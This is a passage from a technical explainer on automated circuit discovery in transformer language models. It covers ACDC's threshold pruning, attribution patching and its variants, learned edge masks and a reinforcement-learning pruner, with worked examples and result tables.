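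Later researchers replaced some of these decisions with fixed rules, which make a search repeatable but still require someone to choose the thresholds. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) keeps a connection if ablating it takes the circuit's performance below a threshold, for example 80%. In *APP* (2025), Andersen, Rudman and colleagues keep a head if its effect is a set number of standard deviations above the average and at least one effect exceeds a fixed minimum. They tried four values for each setting, then chose the smallest circuit that preserved at least 75% of performance in GPT-2 small. They also used a less compute-intensive pruning method to discard an average of 56% of the search space before path patching, which made the search 60% to 93% faster.

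## Pruning connections below a threshold

Conmy and colleagues automated the kind of search Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), tests a model's connections one at a time and deletes those that make little difference. Researchers still have to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and work out what the surviving components do.

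### How the search runs

ACDC takes the model's computational graph, a set of clean prompts that elicit the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. The search starts with the whole graph. To remove a connection, ACDC replaces the value it carries with the one the sender computed on the corrupted prompt, so every test uses noising.

ACDC works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming connections in turn and does the following:

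1. It removes the connection temporarily, leaving all earlier deletions in place.
2. It runs the remaining subgraph on the clean prompts and calculates the average KL divergence of its predictions from the full model's.
3. It deletes the connection for good if the divergence has risen by less than τ, and otherwise restores it.

The condition for deletion is therefore

D(model, subgraph without the connection) − D(model, subgraph with the connection) < τ.

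ACDC never revisits a decision. Because it works backwards from the output, it can easily discard whole components. Once a component has lost all its outgoing connections, nothing it receives can reach the output, so removing its incoming connections does not change the divergence, and ACDC deletes them too.

Conmy and colleagues describe each test as a simple case of causal scrubbing, in which the hypothesis is only that certain connections don't matter. All deleted connections carry activations from the same corrupted prompt, so a test takes one run per prompt. This avoids the exponential growth in computation that comes with testing more detailed hypotheses.

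### An example with six connections

This example uses a model with two components, A followed by B, and six connections. The threshold τ is 0.05, and the divergences are invented.

| Connection tested | Divergence before | Divergence after removal | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → Output | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | keep |
| A → Output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | cut |
| Input → Output | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | cut |
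| A → B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | keep |
| Input → B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | cut |
| Input → A | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.51 | keep |

When ACDC keeps a connection, the divergence returns to its previous value, so the fifth test starts at 0.05 rather than 0.45. The chain Input → A → B → Output remains.

The three cuts added 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 to this circuit's divergence. Each is below the threshold of 0.05, but the total is 0.09, almost twice the threshold. The threshold limits the divergence added by each cut, not the total, so after n cuts the rule guarantees only that the total is below n × τ. For 32,000 cuts at τ = 0.05, that bound is 1,600. Actual totals are far lower, but they can still be many times τ.

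### Redundant connections and the order of testing

Now suppose that A and B each send the output the same information, and that either one is enough.

| Connections removed | Divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A → Output | 0.01 |
| B → Output | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.60 |

With τ = 0.05, ACDC deletes whichever connection it tests first, because removing it raises the divergence by only 0.01. Removing the second would then add 0.59, so ACDC keeps it. The order of testing therefore determines whether A or B stays in the circuit. The final circuit does not show that the model has a second route.

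Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a one-layer model with two heads, built so that its MLP layer outputs 1 if either head does. ACDC found one head and missed the other.

By default, ACDC tests connections from later layers before those from earlier ones, and within a layer it tests heads in descending order of head number. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so when two heads in the same layer perform the same function, the numbering determines which one appears in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found one case where this order affected their results. In a two-layer model with 305 connections, they got better circuits for induction by testing the heads in ascending order.

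Other searches have been less sensitive to order. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared several orders on 1,000 short texts, using a search that cut a connection if replacing its activation with zero left the model's most probable token unchanged. Going through the receiving components in a different order, even a random one, changed the result by only 14 to 27 connections compared with the standard order. Going through the model sender by sender had a much larger effect, and the search deleted 9% of connections instead of about 69%. This comparison doesn't settle how much order matters for ACDC, which uses a different metric and different replacement values.

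### What the threshold means

*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) describes a preset threshold as standard in activation patching too. Activation patching measures each effect with the rest of the model intact. ACDC measures it in the subgraph left by earlier cuts, so the same connection can be kept or removed depending on what was cut before it.

The threshold has the same unit as the metric, so a τ of 0.05 means different things for KL divergence and logit difference. ACDC compares the threshold with a connection's average effect over prompts. If removing a connection raises the KL divergence by 1 on 4 prompts out of 100 and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is 0.04. With τ = 0.05, ACDC would delete the connection, although the model depends on it for those four prompts.

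Researchers rarely know the right τ in advance, so they rerun the whole search at many values. The following results are for a four-layer model that completes Python documentation (the docstring task). The metric in the last column is the logit of the right variable name minus that of a wrong one.

| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
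| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Circuit traced by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

At the lower threshold, the total divergence is 66 times τ. The higher threshold gives a circuit about the size of the hand-traced one, but both small circuits favour a wrong variable name on average. They may contain the most important connections, but they don't reproduce the behaviour. The threshold also affects which heads appear. At τ = 0.095, ACDC missed one head that the original researchers considered helpful but not essential, but it recovered that head at τ = 0.005.

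A sweep over τ need not produce nested circuits, because a higher threshold can keep a connection that a lower one removes. Suppose that removing connection 1 alone raises the divergence by 0.08, removing connection 2 alone raises it by 0.03, and removing both raises it by 0.58. ACDC tests connection 1 first. With τ = 0.10, it cuts connection 1 and then keeps connection 2, since removing that as well would add 0.50. With τ = 0.05, it keeps connection 1 and then cuts connection 2. The two circuits are the same size but have no connection in common.

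A threshold sets the smallest effect a connection must have to be kept and lets the size of the circuit vary. The alternative is to keep a fixed number of connections. Barez and colleagues note that one simple approach is to score each connection and select the highest. Fixing the number makes it easier to compare methods or tasks, but it sets no minimum effect for the connections kept. If a task depends on 40 connections, keeping 100 adds 60 unnecessary ones, and keeping 20 leaves out half of the mechanism.

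Ranking connections by the effect of noising each one separately can also drop both of two redundant connections, whereas ACDC keeps one. HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning) is a ranking method that Conmy and colleagues adapted from Michel and colleagues' study of head removal. In the one-layer model with two redundant heads, HISP found neither head.

### Components that work against the right answer

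Whether ACDC keeps heads such as the negative name movers depends on the metric and on whether the rule uses the sign of a change.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with a logit difference of 2. Removing a helpful connection lowers the difference to 1, and removing a harmful one raises it to 3. The divergences in the table follow from these differences.

| | Helpful connection removed | Harmful connection removed |
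|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 → 1 | 2 → 3 |
| KL divergence from the model | 0 → 0.067 | 0 → 0.041 |
| Logit-difference rule, τ = 0.5 | keep | cut |
| KL rule, τ = 0.03 | keep | keep |
| KL rule, τ = 0.05 | keep | cut |

The logit-difference rule deletes a connection unless removing it lowers the logit difference by at least τ. Removing a harmful connection raises the difference, so the rule deletes it at any threshold. (Conmy and colleagues print the general form of this rule with its two terms reversed, which must be a slip, since that version would delete the connections the task needs most.)

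KL divergence rises whether the model becomes less or more confident. In this example, both connections change the logit difference by 1, but the harmful one has a smaller effect on KL divergence, so a threshold of 0.05 removes only the harmful one.

Earlier cuts can also hide a harmful connection. If they have lowered the logit difference from 2 to 1 and removing the harmful connection brings it back to 2, the divergence falls from 0.067 to 0, and the KL rule deletes the connection at any threshold. This may help explain why Conmy and colleagues recovered the negative name movers only at very low thresholds with KL divergence. They never recovered them with logit difference.

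An absolute rule deletes a connection only if the metric changes by less than τ in either direction, so it would keep the harmful connection in the example. Barez and colleagues describe ACDC as using this rule, but the original algorithm uses the signed one. Conmy and colleagues tried an absolute rule on the IOI task, and it recovered the hand-traced circuit less well than either signed rule.

They also tried a rule that keeps the subgraph's logit difference close to the full model's. In an early version on the IOI task, the subgraph's logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0 during a single run. When it was above the full model's value, the search discarded components that would have been kept when it was below, so the results depended even more on the order of testing.

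### Recovering circuits that people had traced by hand

Conmy and colleagues' best-known result comes from the Greater-Than task, for which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced a circuit by hand. The prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and GPT-2 small should continue it with a number above 17. The metric is the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. With this metric and τ = 0.01585, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

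The result has high precision but limited coverage. ACDC found 26% of the 262 connections in Conmy and colleagues' own reconstruction of the hand-traced circuit. Some of the connections it missed may not matter, because the reconstruction links every component in one group to every component in the next, whether or not anyone had tested that connection.

On the IOI task, a run with τ = 0.0575 kept nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit. They come from three groups and are enough to complete the task. The paper's appendix lists previous-token heads among the nine in one place and as missing in another. Lowering τ to 0.00398 gave 443 connections, involving previous-token heads and negative name movers but also several heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified. The search may have included these extra heads by mistake, or they may be parts of the mechanism that the hand-traced circuit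 lacks.

To compare methods across thresholds, Conmy and colleagues plotted the share of reference connections each method found against the share of other connections it wrongly included. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect search and about 0.5 for random guessing. They compared their method with HISP and Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep. All three methods used activations from corrupted prompts.

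| Task | Metric | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

When Conmy and colleagues used KL divergence as the metric, ACDC had the highest AUC on all three tasks. The other two methods choose components rather than connections, which could put them at a disadvantage, but ACDC also came first when only the components were scored. With the tasks' own metrics, it came first only on the docstring task.

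The run with 68 connections used the Greater-Than task's own metric, for which the AUC was 0.461. These results are consistent because one threshold can give a precise circuit while others do badly, but the best-known result is not typical of that setting.

The results also depend on the replacement values. When Conmy and colleagues used zeros instead of corrupted activations with KL divergence, ACDC's AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.539 on the IOI task and from 0.853 to 0.701 on Greater-Than. But on two small models compiled from known programs, zeros gave perfect scores and corrupted activations gave poor ones. They conclude that all three methods are very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, and that ACDC is not robust.

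They also checked whether the methods would find circuits where none exist. They shuffled some of a trained model's weights, which destroys its ability to do the task but preserves properties such as the average size of the activations, and then searched the shuffled model for a subgraph that imitates the original. HISP and Subnetwork Probing found such subgraphs to some degree when removed activations were replaced with zeros. Subnetwork Probing also did so, to a lesser extent, when they were replaced with corrupted activations. These results give less reason to think that ACDC finds nonexistent circuits.

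### A first use on an untraced behaviour

Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small predicts "he" after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". Their corrupted prompts began with "That person" instead of a name. They treated each component at several important positions as a separate node so they could see where in the sentence information travels.

With τ = 0.05, ACDC found a circuit in which the MLP layer 7 node at the word "is" had more incoming connections than any other node. This was unexpected, since "is" has no gender. The circuit suggests that the model passes information about the name to "is" and reads it from there at the end. To test this, Mathwin and colleagues examined an ordinary run and found that heads in layers 4 and 6 attend from "is" to the name, while two later heads attend back to "is". They also tested the intermediate steps with path patching.

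However, dividing the model by position makes the graph larger, and the docstring experiments left out this division to save time. ACDC therefore could not distinguish the different functions that one head in that model has at two positions.

### Running cost and stated limits

ACDC runs every prompt for each test, and it must test connections one at a time because each outcome determines the subgraph for the next test. With 32,000 connections and the 50 prompts used for the IOI task, it needs up to 1.6 million prompt runs. The search that found nine heads took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 processor, but Conmy and colleagues had simplified the graph by giving each head a single input instead of separate queries, keys and values. Larger searches that kept more than 10% of the connections sometimes took several hours. Barez and colleagues list sequential pruning as ACDC's main computational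 burden, and also list its sensitivity to order and threshold as a drawback. Gradient methods reduce the computation by estimating all the effects together.

Conmy and colleagues name two obstacles to full automation. Searches that optimise a single metric tend to miss some kinds of component, especially negative ones, and the results vary with the metric and other settings. Their AUC figures measure agreement with circuits found by earlier researchers, and they caution that these circuits probably include unnecessary connections and leave out important ones.

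### Removing effects that belong to other skills

Even an accurate search may include connections unrelated to the behaviour under study, because it finds everything the model needs for the chosen prompts. If some prompts in an induction dataset also involve arithmetic, the circuit may include connections for arithmetic. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, try to remove such connections after pruning. They look for "skill paths", chains of components that serve one skill, such as induction.

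Chen and colleagues first divide each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 terms that add up exactly to its output. An MLP layer is nonlinear, so its response to two inputs together differs from the sum of its responses to each. They assign the difference to a separate "compensation" term. If an MLP squared its input and received 2 from attention and 3 from the residual stream, its output would be (2 + 3)² = 25. The separate responses would be 4 and 9, and the compensation term would be the remaining 12.

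The decomposition is exact because the compensation term contains whatever is left over, but the interaction between the inputs remains. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues always keep the compensation terms' connections, so the search never tests that part of the computation.

The second step is pruning, with ACDC as the default method. Chen and colleagues build a separate circuit for every ten samples instead of one for the whole dataset. They do this for three versions of each text. In an example from the 2024 version, these are:

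- **Original text:** "chinese lesson 1.2: chinese", which the model continues with "lesson", as induction predicts.
- **Background text:** "chinese lesson 1.2: The", which keeps most of the context but no longer calls for induction.
- **Self text:** "chinese", which shows what the model does with the last token alone.

The third step compares the circuits. For each path, Chen and colleagues calculate

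skill effect = share of cases where the path is in the original text's circuit but in neither of the other two.

They keep the path if this share exceeds a second threshold, δ, which they recommend setting between 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose a path occurs in 80 of 100 circuits for the original texts, but in 25 of those cases it also occurs in the circuit for the background or self text. Its skill effect is 0.55, so a δ of 0.6 removes it. Despite its name, the skill effect is a frequency, so a path that narrowly survives the pruning every time can have a high value even if it has little influence on the output.

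Chen and colleagues studied three skills: using the previous token, induction, and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). When they removed 500 random paths from the pruned graphs, the model still produced its original output in 18% to 30% of cases, compared with at most 8% when they removed the paths for a skill.

The skill paths clearly matter, but this test doesn't show that they are specific to their skills, because removing the paths for any one skill damaged all the others about equally. The 2024 version has a more informative control, which removes only the paths of another skill that the tested skill doesn't share. The original output then stayed the same in at least 81% of cases, which suggests that the damage came mainly from removing shared paths.

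Chen and colleagues conclude that complex skills contain simpler ones. Their evidence is that 74% of the induction connections also belong to the previous-token skill, compared with 19% when they used ACDC circuits without the extra step. The increase was similar with four other pruning methods.

These figures don't fully support the conclusion. If induction contains the previous-token skill, most previous-token connections should occur in the induction paths, but the 74% is the share of induction connections that occur in the previous-token paths. The results for Greater-Than are also hard to reconcile with the claim. About 68% of its connections belong to the previous-token skill, so if induction contained that skill, at least 68% should belong to induction too, but the reported figure is 13%.

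It is also unclear which procedure produced the results. The 2024 version replaces activations with zeros and decides what to prune by checking whether the most probable token changes, while the 2026 version uses ACDC with corrupted activations and KL divergence. Yet both report the same overlaps for their main method, numbers of paths and removal test results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that skill paths can't reproduce the model's output, because the method leaves out the background and self effects by design. This rules out checking the paths with the usual faithfulness score. They tested the method only on GPT-2 small. It also multiplies the computation needed for pruning, because every set of ten samples requires three searches.

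## Faster estimates and learned masks

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests, which becomes impractical in larger models. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Counted the same way, GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 25 heads, has about 2.2 million, which is 69 times as many connections for 12 times as many parameters. Testing every connection in GPT-2 XL on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take about 2.2 billion forward passes (runs of the model from input to output), and each pass requires more compute than in GPT-2 small.

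Dividing a model more finely makes the problem worse because there are more components to patch. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) consider a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Treating every neuron at every position as a separate component gives 2.7 billion components to patch.

Researchers can avoid these runs in two main ways. They can estimate all the effects together from gradients, or they can learn which connections to keep by adjusting the whole subgraph at once.

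### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, treats the model as if it were linear near one of the two prompts. Let a be an activation on the clean prompt, a′ the same activation on the corrupted prompt, and M(a) the metric as a function of that activation. The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the metric changes when each number in a changes slightly. Taylor's theorem states that

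M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a) + terms in the square and higher powers of (a′ − a).

Dropping the higher terms leaves

estimated change in the metric = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

Suppose a component outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.4) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.8, −0.5). The output changes by (−1.5, 0.4), so the estimate is −1.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −1.4.

The method is fast because a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. It needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, after which every estimate is a simple multiplication. In Nanda's example, exact patching of each head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, since a backward pass takes roughly twice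 as much compute as a forward pass, so it is about 30,000 times as fast.

The estimate approximates noising if the researcher takes the gradient on the clean prompt, and denoising if the researcher takes it on the corrupted prompt, as Nanda does.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to connections and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). A component's input is the sum of what earlier components send it. Changing what component u sends to component v therefore changes v's input by the same amount, and

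score(u → v) = (change in u's output) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input).

In the example above, suppose only v and w receive the component's output, and the gradients at their inputs are (0.2, −0.1) and (0.6, −0.4). The two connections have scores of −0.34 and −1.06, which add up to the component's score of −1.4. The backward pass already computes the gradient at every input, so scoring connections takes no extra runs.

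The estimates can be inaccurate. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by exact patching. The slope of the best-fitting line was 0.53, so the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. The largest errors involved connections from the embeddings.

EAP still recovered the hand-traced circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Finding the important connections requires only that they score higher than the rest, even if the scores themselves are wrong. (Syed and colleagues write that ACDC's forward passes increase exponentially with the number of components. But ACDC tests each connection once, and the number of connections grows only with the square of the number of components.)

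Nanda found that the estimates for GPT-2 small on the IOI task were good for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. A linear approximation works best for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large change.

EAP also can't use KL divergence as its metric. On the clean prompt, the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum. The gradient there is therefore zero, so every connection scores zero.

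### Flat regions and averaged gradients

A more general failure occurs when the metric is flat at the clean activation but not further away. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and s is its attention score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". With only two positions to choose from, the softmax gives

attention to "Mary" = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Let the metric be 4 times this weight. On the clean prompt, s is 8 and the weight is 0.9997. On the corrupted prompt, s is −2 and the weight is 0.119. Corrupting s changes the metric by 4 × (0.119 − 0.9997) = −3.52.

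At s = 8, however, almost all the attention is already on "Mary", so a small change in s has hardly any effect. The gradient there is 0.00134, so attribution patching estimates a change of −10 × 0.00134 = −0.013. This is 0.4% of the true effect, and a threshold of 0.05 would discard the connection.

Hanna and colleagues address the problem with integrated gradients, an older method for measuring how much each part of an input matters. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, from mostly corrupted to fully clean. It runs the model on each blend and replaces the clean gradient in the EAP formula with the average over these runs. If s moves evenly from −2 to 8, the estimates in the example are:

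| Gradient used | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt only | −0.013 |
| Corrupted prompt only | −4.20 |
| Average of clean and corrupted | −2.11 |
| Average over 5 steps | −3.00 |
| Average over 50 steps | −3.48 |
| True change | −3.52 |

EAP-IG with five steps takes about five times as long as EAP. Hanna and colleagues found little benefit from more than five steps, and averaging the clean and corrupted gradients did about as well as EAP-IG on five of their six tasks. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because its gradient isn't zero on the blended inputs.

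On all six tasks, EAP-IG's scores for GPT-2 small correlated above 0.8 with those from exact patching, always more strongly than EAP's. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the connections agreed less well with the exact ranking than EAP's. Its advantage was mainly among the 50 or so most important connections. On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave a low score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. Without that connection, its circuits didn't reproduce the behaviour at all until they had 1,000 connections.

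EAP-IG didn't always match exact patching. Circuits built from exact scores quickly exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8 on the IOI task with logit difference as the metric, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. These 2024 results are from a small model. Hanna and colleagues also found EAP-IG at least as good as EAP in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, but exact patching needed too much compute to be included in that comparison.

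Other variants compute gradients at different points. One blends the activations inside the model instead of the embeddings. As Mueller and colleagues point out, this requires a separate set of steps for each layer, whereas EAP-IG needs only one set, at the input. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the prompts with a path that adapts to the model's gradients to avoid flat regions. Finding this path requires gradients at every step, so EAP-GP also needs several passes.

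### Effects that cancel out

Kramár and colleagues correct for attention saturation more directly. Their method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly after changing a query or key, and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, the weight changes by −0.88 and the metric's gradient with respect to the weight is 4, so the estimate is −3.52, which is exact because the metric there is linear in the weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

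AtP* also deals with components that affect the output in opposite directions through different routes. Suppose a component changes the metric by 2.0 directly and by −1.8 through a later layer, for a total of 0.2. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true total.

The remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the negative effect, the estimate is 2.0, so the component no longer looks unimportant. GradDrop takes 12 backward passes for GPT-2 small. In tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, it helped most on single prompt pairs. It helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many pairs, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

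Effects can cancel between prompts too. If corrupting a component raises the metric by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each prompt's effect before averaging.

A connection's scores can also cancel between token positions. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes the usual calculation, which adds up the scores over all positions before averaging over prompts. A connection that scores +1 at "John" and −1 at "to" gets a total of zero. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), Haklay, Orgad and colleagues keep these scores separate. Positions don't line up across prompts of different lengths, so the method labels spans by role, such as the subject, and compares spans with the same label. In a 15-token prompt, separating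 the positions turns GPT-2 small's 32,491 scores into about 487,000. The gradients come from the same backward pass, but the search has many more candidates, and a person or a language model has to define the labels.

These methods still need a good corrupted prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG both require one that lines up with the clean prompt.

### Correcting for curvature

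Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, go back to the Taylor series and add the next term. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the corrected estimate is

δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ.

Computing the whole matrix would take far too much compute, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. A high score means curvature could substantially change the estimate.

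In the attention example, the second term is −0.067, five times the first, so the reliability score correctly marks the estimate as unreliable. But the corrected value, −0.080, is still far from the true value of −3.52, because the curvature is also small where the attention is saturated. The multi-step version divides the change into smaller steps and applies the correction at each. With five steps it gives −3.80, an error of 8%.

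Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Some of their results are:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
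| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The five-step correction greatly improves the estimates for the IOI task in two of these models, but makes little difference for facts. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. The paper's text reports that the one-step correction cuts the error on attention heads by 72–90%, but its main table shows a reduction that large for only one of the fourteen model–task pairs.

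In GPT-2 small, the correction moved head 4.11 from 27th place to 12th, while its true place was 7th. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues had classified it as a previous-token head.)

The correction may not save computation. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the one-step version and ten for the five-step version. Exact patching of a head takes one forward pass, which Nanda estimates requires about half as much computation as a backward pass. The reliability score also requires the extra computation, because it contains the same second-order term as the correction. For individual heads, exact patching should therefore take less computation and be more accurate.

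Their main comparison at large scale is with integrated gradients, which they estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more. That estimate is for a version that handles each head separately, whereas EAP-IG scores all the connections together in five steps.

### From scores to a subgraph

The scores rank connections, but a researcher still has to decide which ones form the circuit. Syed and colleagues keep the n highest-scoring connections and report results for every n.

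Neither this rule nor a threshold guarantees a connected circuit. Suppose the connection from the input to A scores 0.9, but A's influence is spread over nine outgoing connections that score 0.1 each. The input's connection to B scores 0.5, and B's connection to the output scores 0.4. Keeping only the two highest-scoring connections, from the input to A and from the input to B, leaves neither component with a route to the output, so the circuit can't affect the output.

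Hanna and colleagues instead use a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring connection into a component already in the circuit. In the example, it first adds B's connection to the output, then the input's connection to B, which completes a path. Every component added this way has a path to the output, but it can still have no input. On subject–verb agreement, the circuits that EAP selected with 100 and 200 connections disappeared once Hanna and colleagues removed such components.

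*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* uses binary search to find the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target performance. For GPT-2 small, this requires testing about 15 circuits. The search is reliable only if performance rises steadily as the circuit grows, but adding a component that works against the right answer can lower performance.

Researchers can also use the estimates as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues ran exact patching on components in order of estimated effect, largest first, which revealed any whose effect had been overestimated. This doesn't find important components with low estimates, so they also patched random subsets of the remaining components. They compared subsets that included a component with subsets that didn't, which gave a statistical upper limit on the effect they could have missed. Syed and colleagues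 ran ACDC on the subgraph that EAP had selected, and this combination did better than EAP alone on the docstring task.

### Learning a mask

All the rules above start from scores that treat connections one at a time. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, search for the whole subgraph together. Their method gives every connection a mask value between 0 and 1, so that

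what v receives from u = mask × (u's current output) + (1 − mask) × (u's corrupted output).

A mask of 1 keeps the connection and a mask of 0 replaces it with its corrupted value. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts all the masks to minimise

KL divergence from the full model + penalty for connections kept.

The penalty pushes the number of remaining connections towards a target the researcher sets. During training, each mask value is sampled from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, which makes it easier to round the masks to a definite circuit at the end.

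A joint search can handle a pair of redundant connections better than separate scores, which can rank both too low to keep. Suppose again that removing either connection raises the divergence by 0.01, while removing both raises it by 0.60. If the penalty is 0.05 per connection kept, the increase in divergence plus the penalty is 0.10 for keeping both, 0.06 for keeping one and 0.60 for keeping neither. The best mask therefore keeps one, as ACDC does.

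The largest model that Bhaskar and colleagues tested was CodeLlama-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter programming model. On a simple task, they found circuits that matched the model's performance with less than 0.04% of its connections. The method needs a training run for every task. It also takes more memory, because the model has to keep each component's output separately instead of only their running sum.

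Optimising for faithfulness also makes a high faithfulness score weaker evidence that the model uses the circuit. When Conmy and colleagues applied Subnetwork Probing, another method that learns a mask, to a model whose weights they had shuffled, it found subgraphs that partly imitated a trained model.

### Learning how to prune

A mask learned for one task doesn't help with the next. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead trains a neural network to do the pruning, in the hope that it will learn a procedure that works on new tasks. For each task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG first reduces the graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring connections. The network, or policy, then repeatedly chooses to cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, to cut all of one component's outgoing connections, or to stop. It can't undo a cut. After each cut, one forward pass over the prompts measures the circuit's faithfulness.

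The reward for a cut is the change it makes in

w × (share of the 3,000 connections removed) − λ × (shortfall from the target faithfulness).

The shortfall is zero as long as the circuit meets its target. With w = 1 and λ = 10, cutting 30 connections gives a reward of 0.01 if the circuit still meets the target. If the cut moves the circuit from the target to 0.02 below it, the reward is 0.01 − 0.20 = −0.19. The policy therefore learns to remove as many connections as it can while keeping the circuit from falling below the target.

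Khadka trained the policy on twelve tasks (four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion) and tested it on seven others. The table gives the number of connections each method needed for a faithfulness of at least 0.9, here measured by KL divergence, with the number of forward passes in brackets. EAP-IG used logit difference and the greedy rule, and selecting connections takes no further forward passes once the scores are computed. In the opposite syllogism, the prompt states that statements A and B are opposite and that A is true, so the correct completion is that B is false.

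| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 (9,782) | 2,000 | 700 (2,494) |

ACDC found the smallest circuits on nine of the ten tasks in Khadka's comparison. On the tenth, naming a given country's capital, it scored no higher than 0.72 at any of the three thresholds tried. EAP-IG used by far the least compute, and its circuits were small on some tasks but very large on others.

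The pass counts for MechRL exclude training, which took about 600,000 passes. For the pronoun and syllogism tasks, they also exclude about 40,000 passes of additional training per task, more than ACDC used for its entire search. Without the additional training, the policy still found circuits for all seven new tasks, but they were larger and mostly less faithful. On the opposite syllogism, for instance, the circuit had 779 connections and a faithfulness of 0.85 without it, compared with 700 and 0.94 with it.

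The policy does more than copy the ranking it receives. Between 30% and 50% of the connections it kept would not have been in a same-sized circuit built from the highest EAP-IG scores, and removing them lowered faithfulness on nine of ten tasks. But the policy can't recover a connection that the first filter discarded, so Khadka left out induction, which needed about 16,000 candidate connections, half of the entire graph, for a faithful circuit.

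## Components that back each other up or depend on each other

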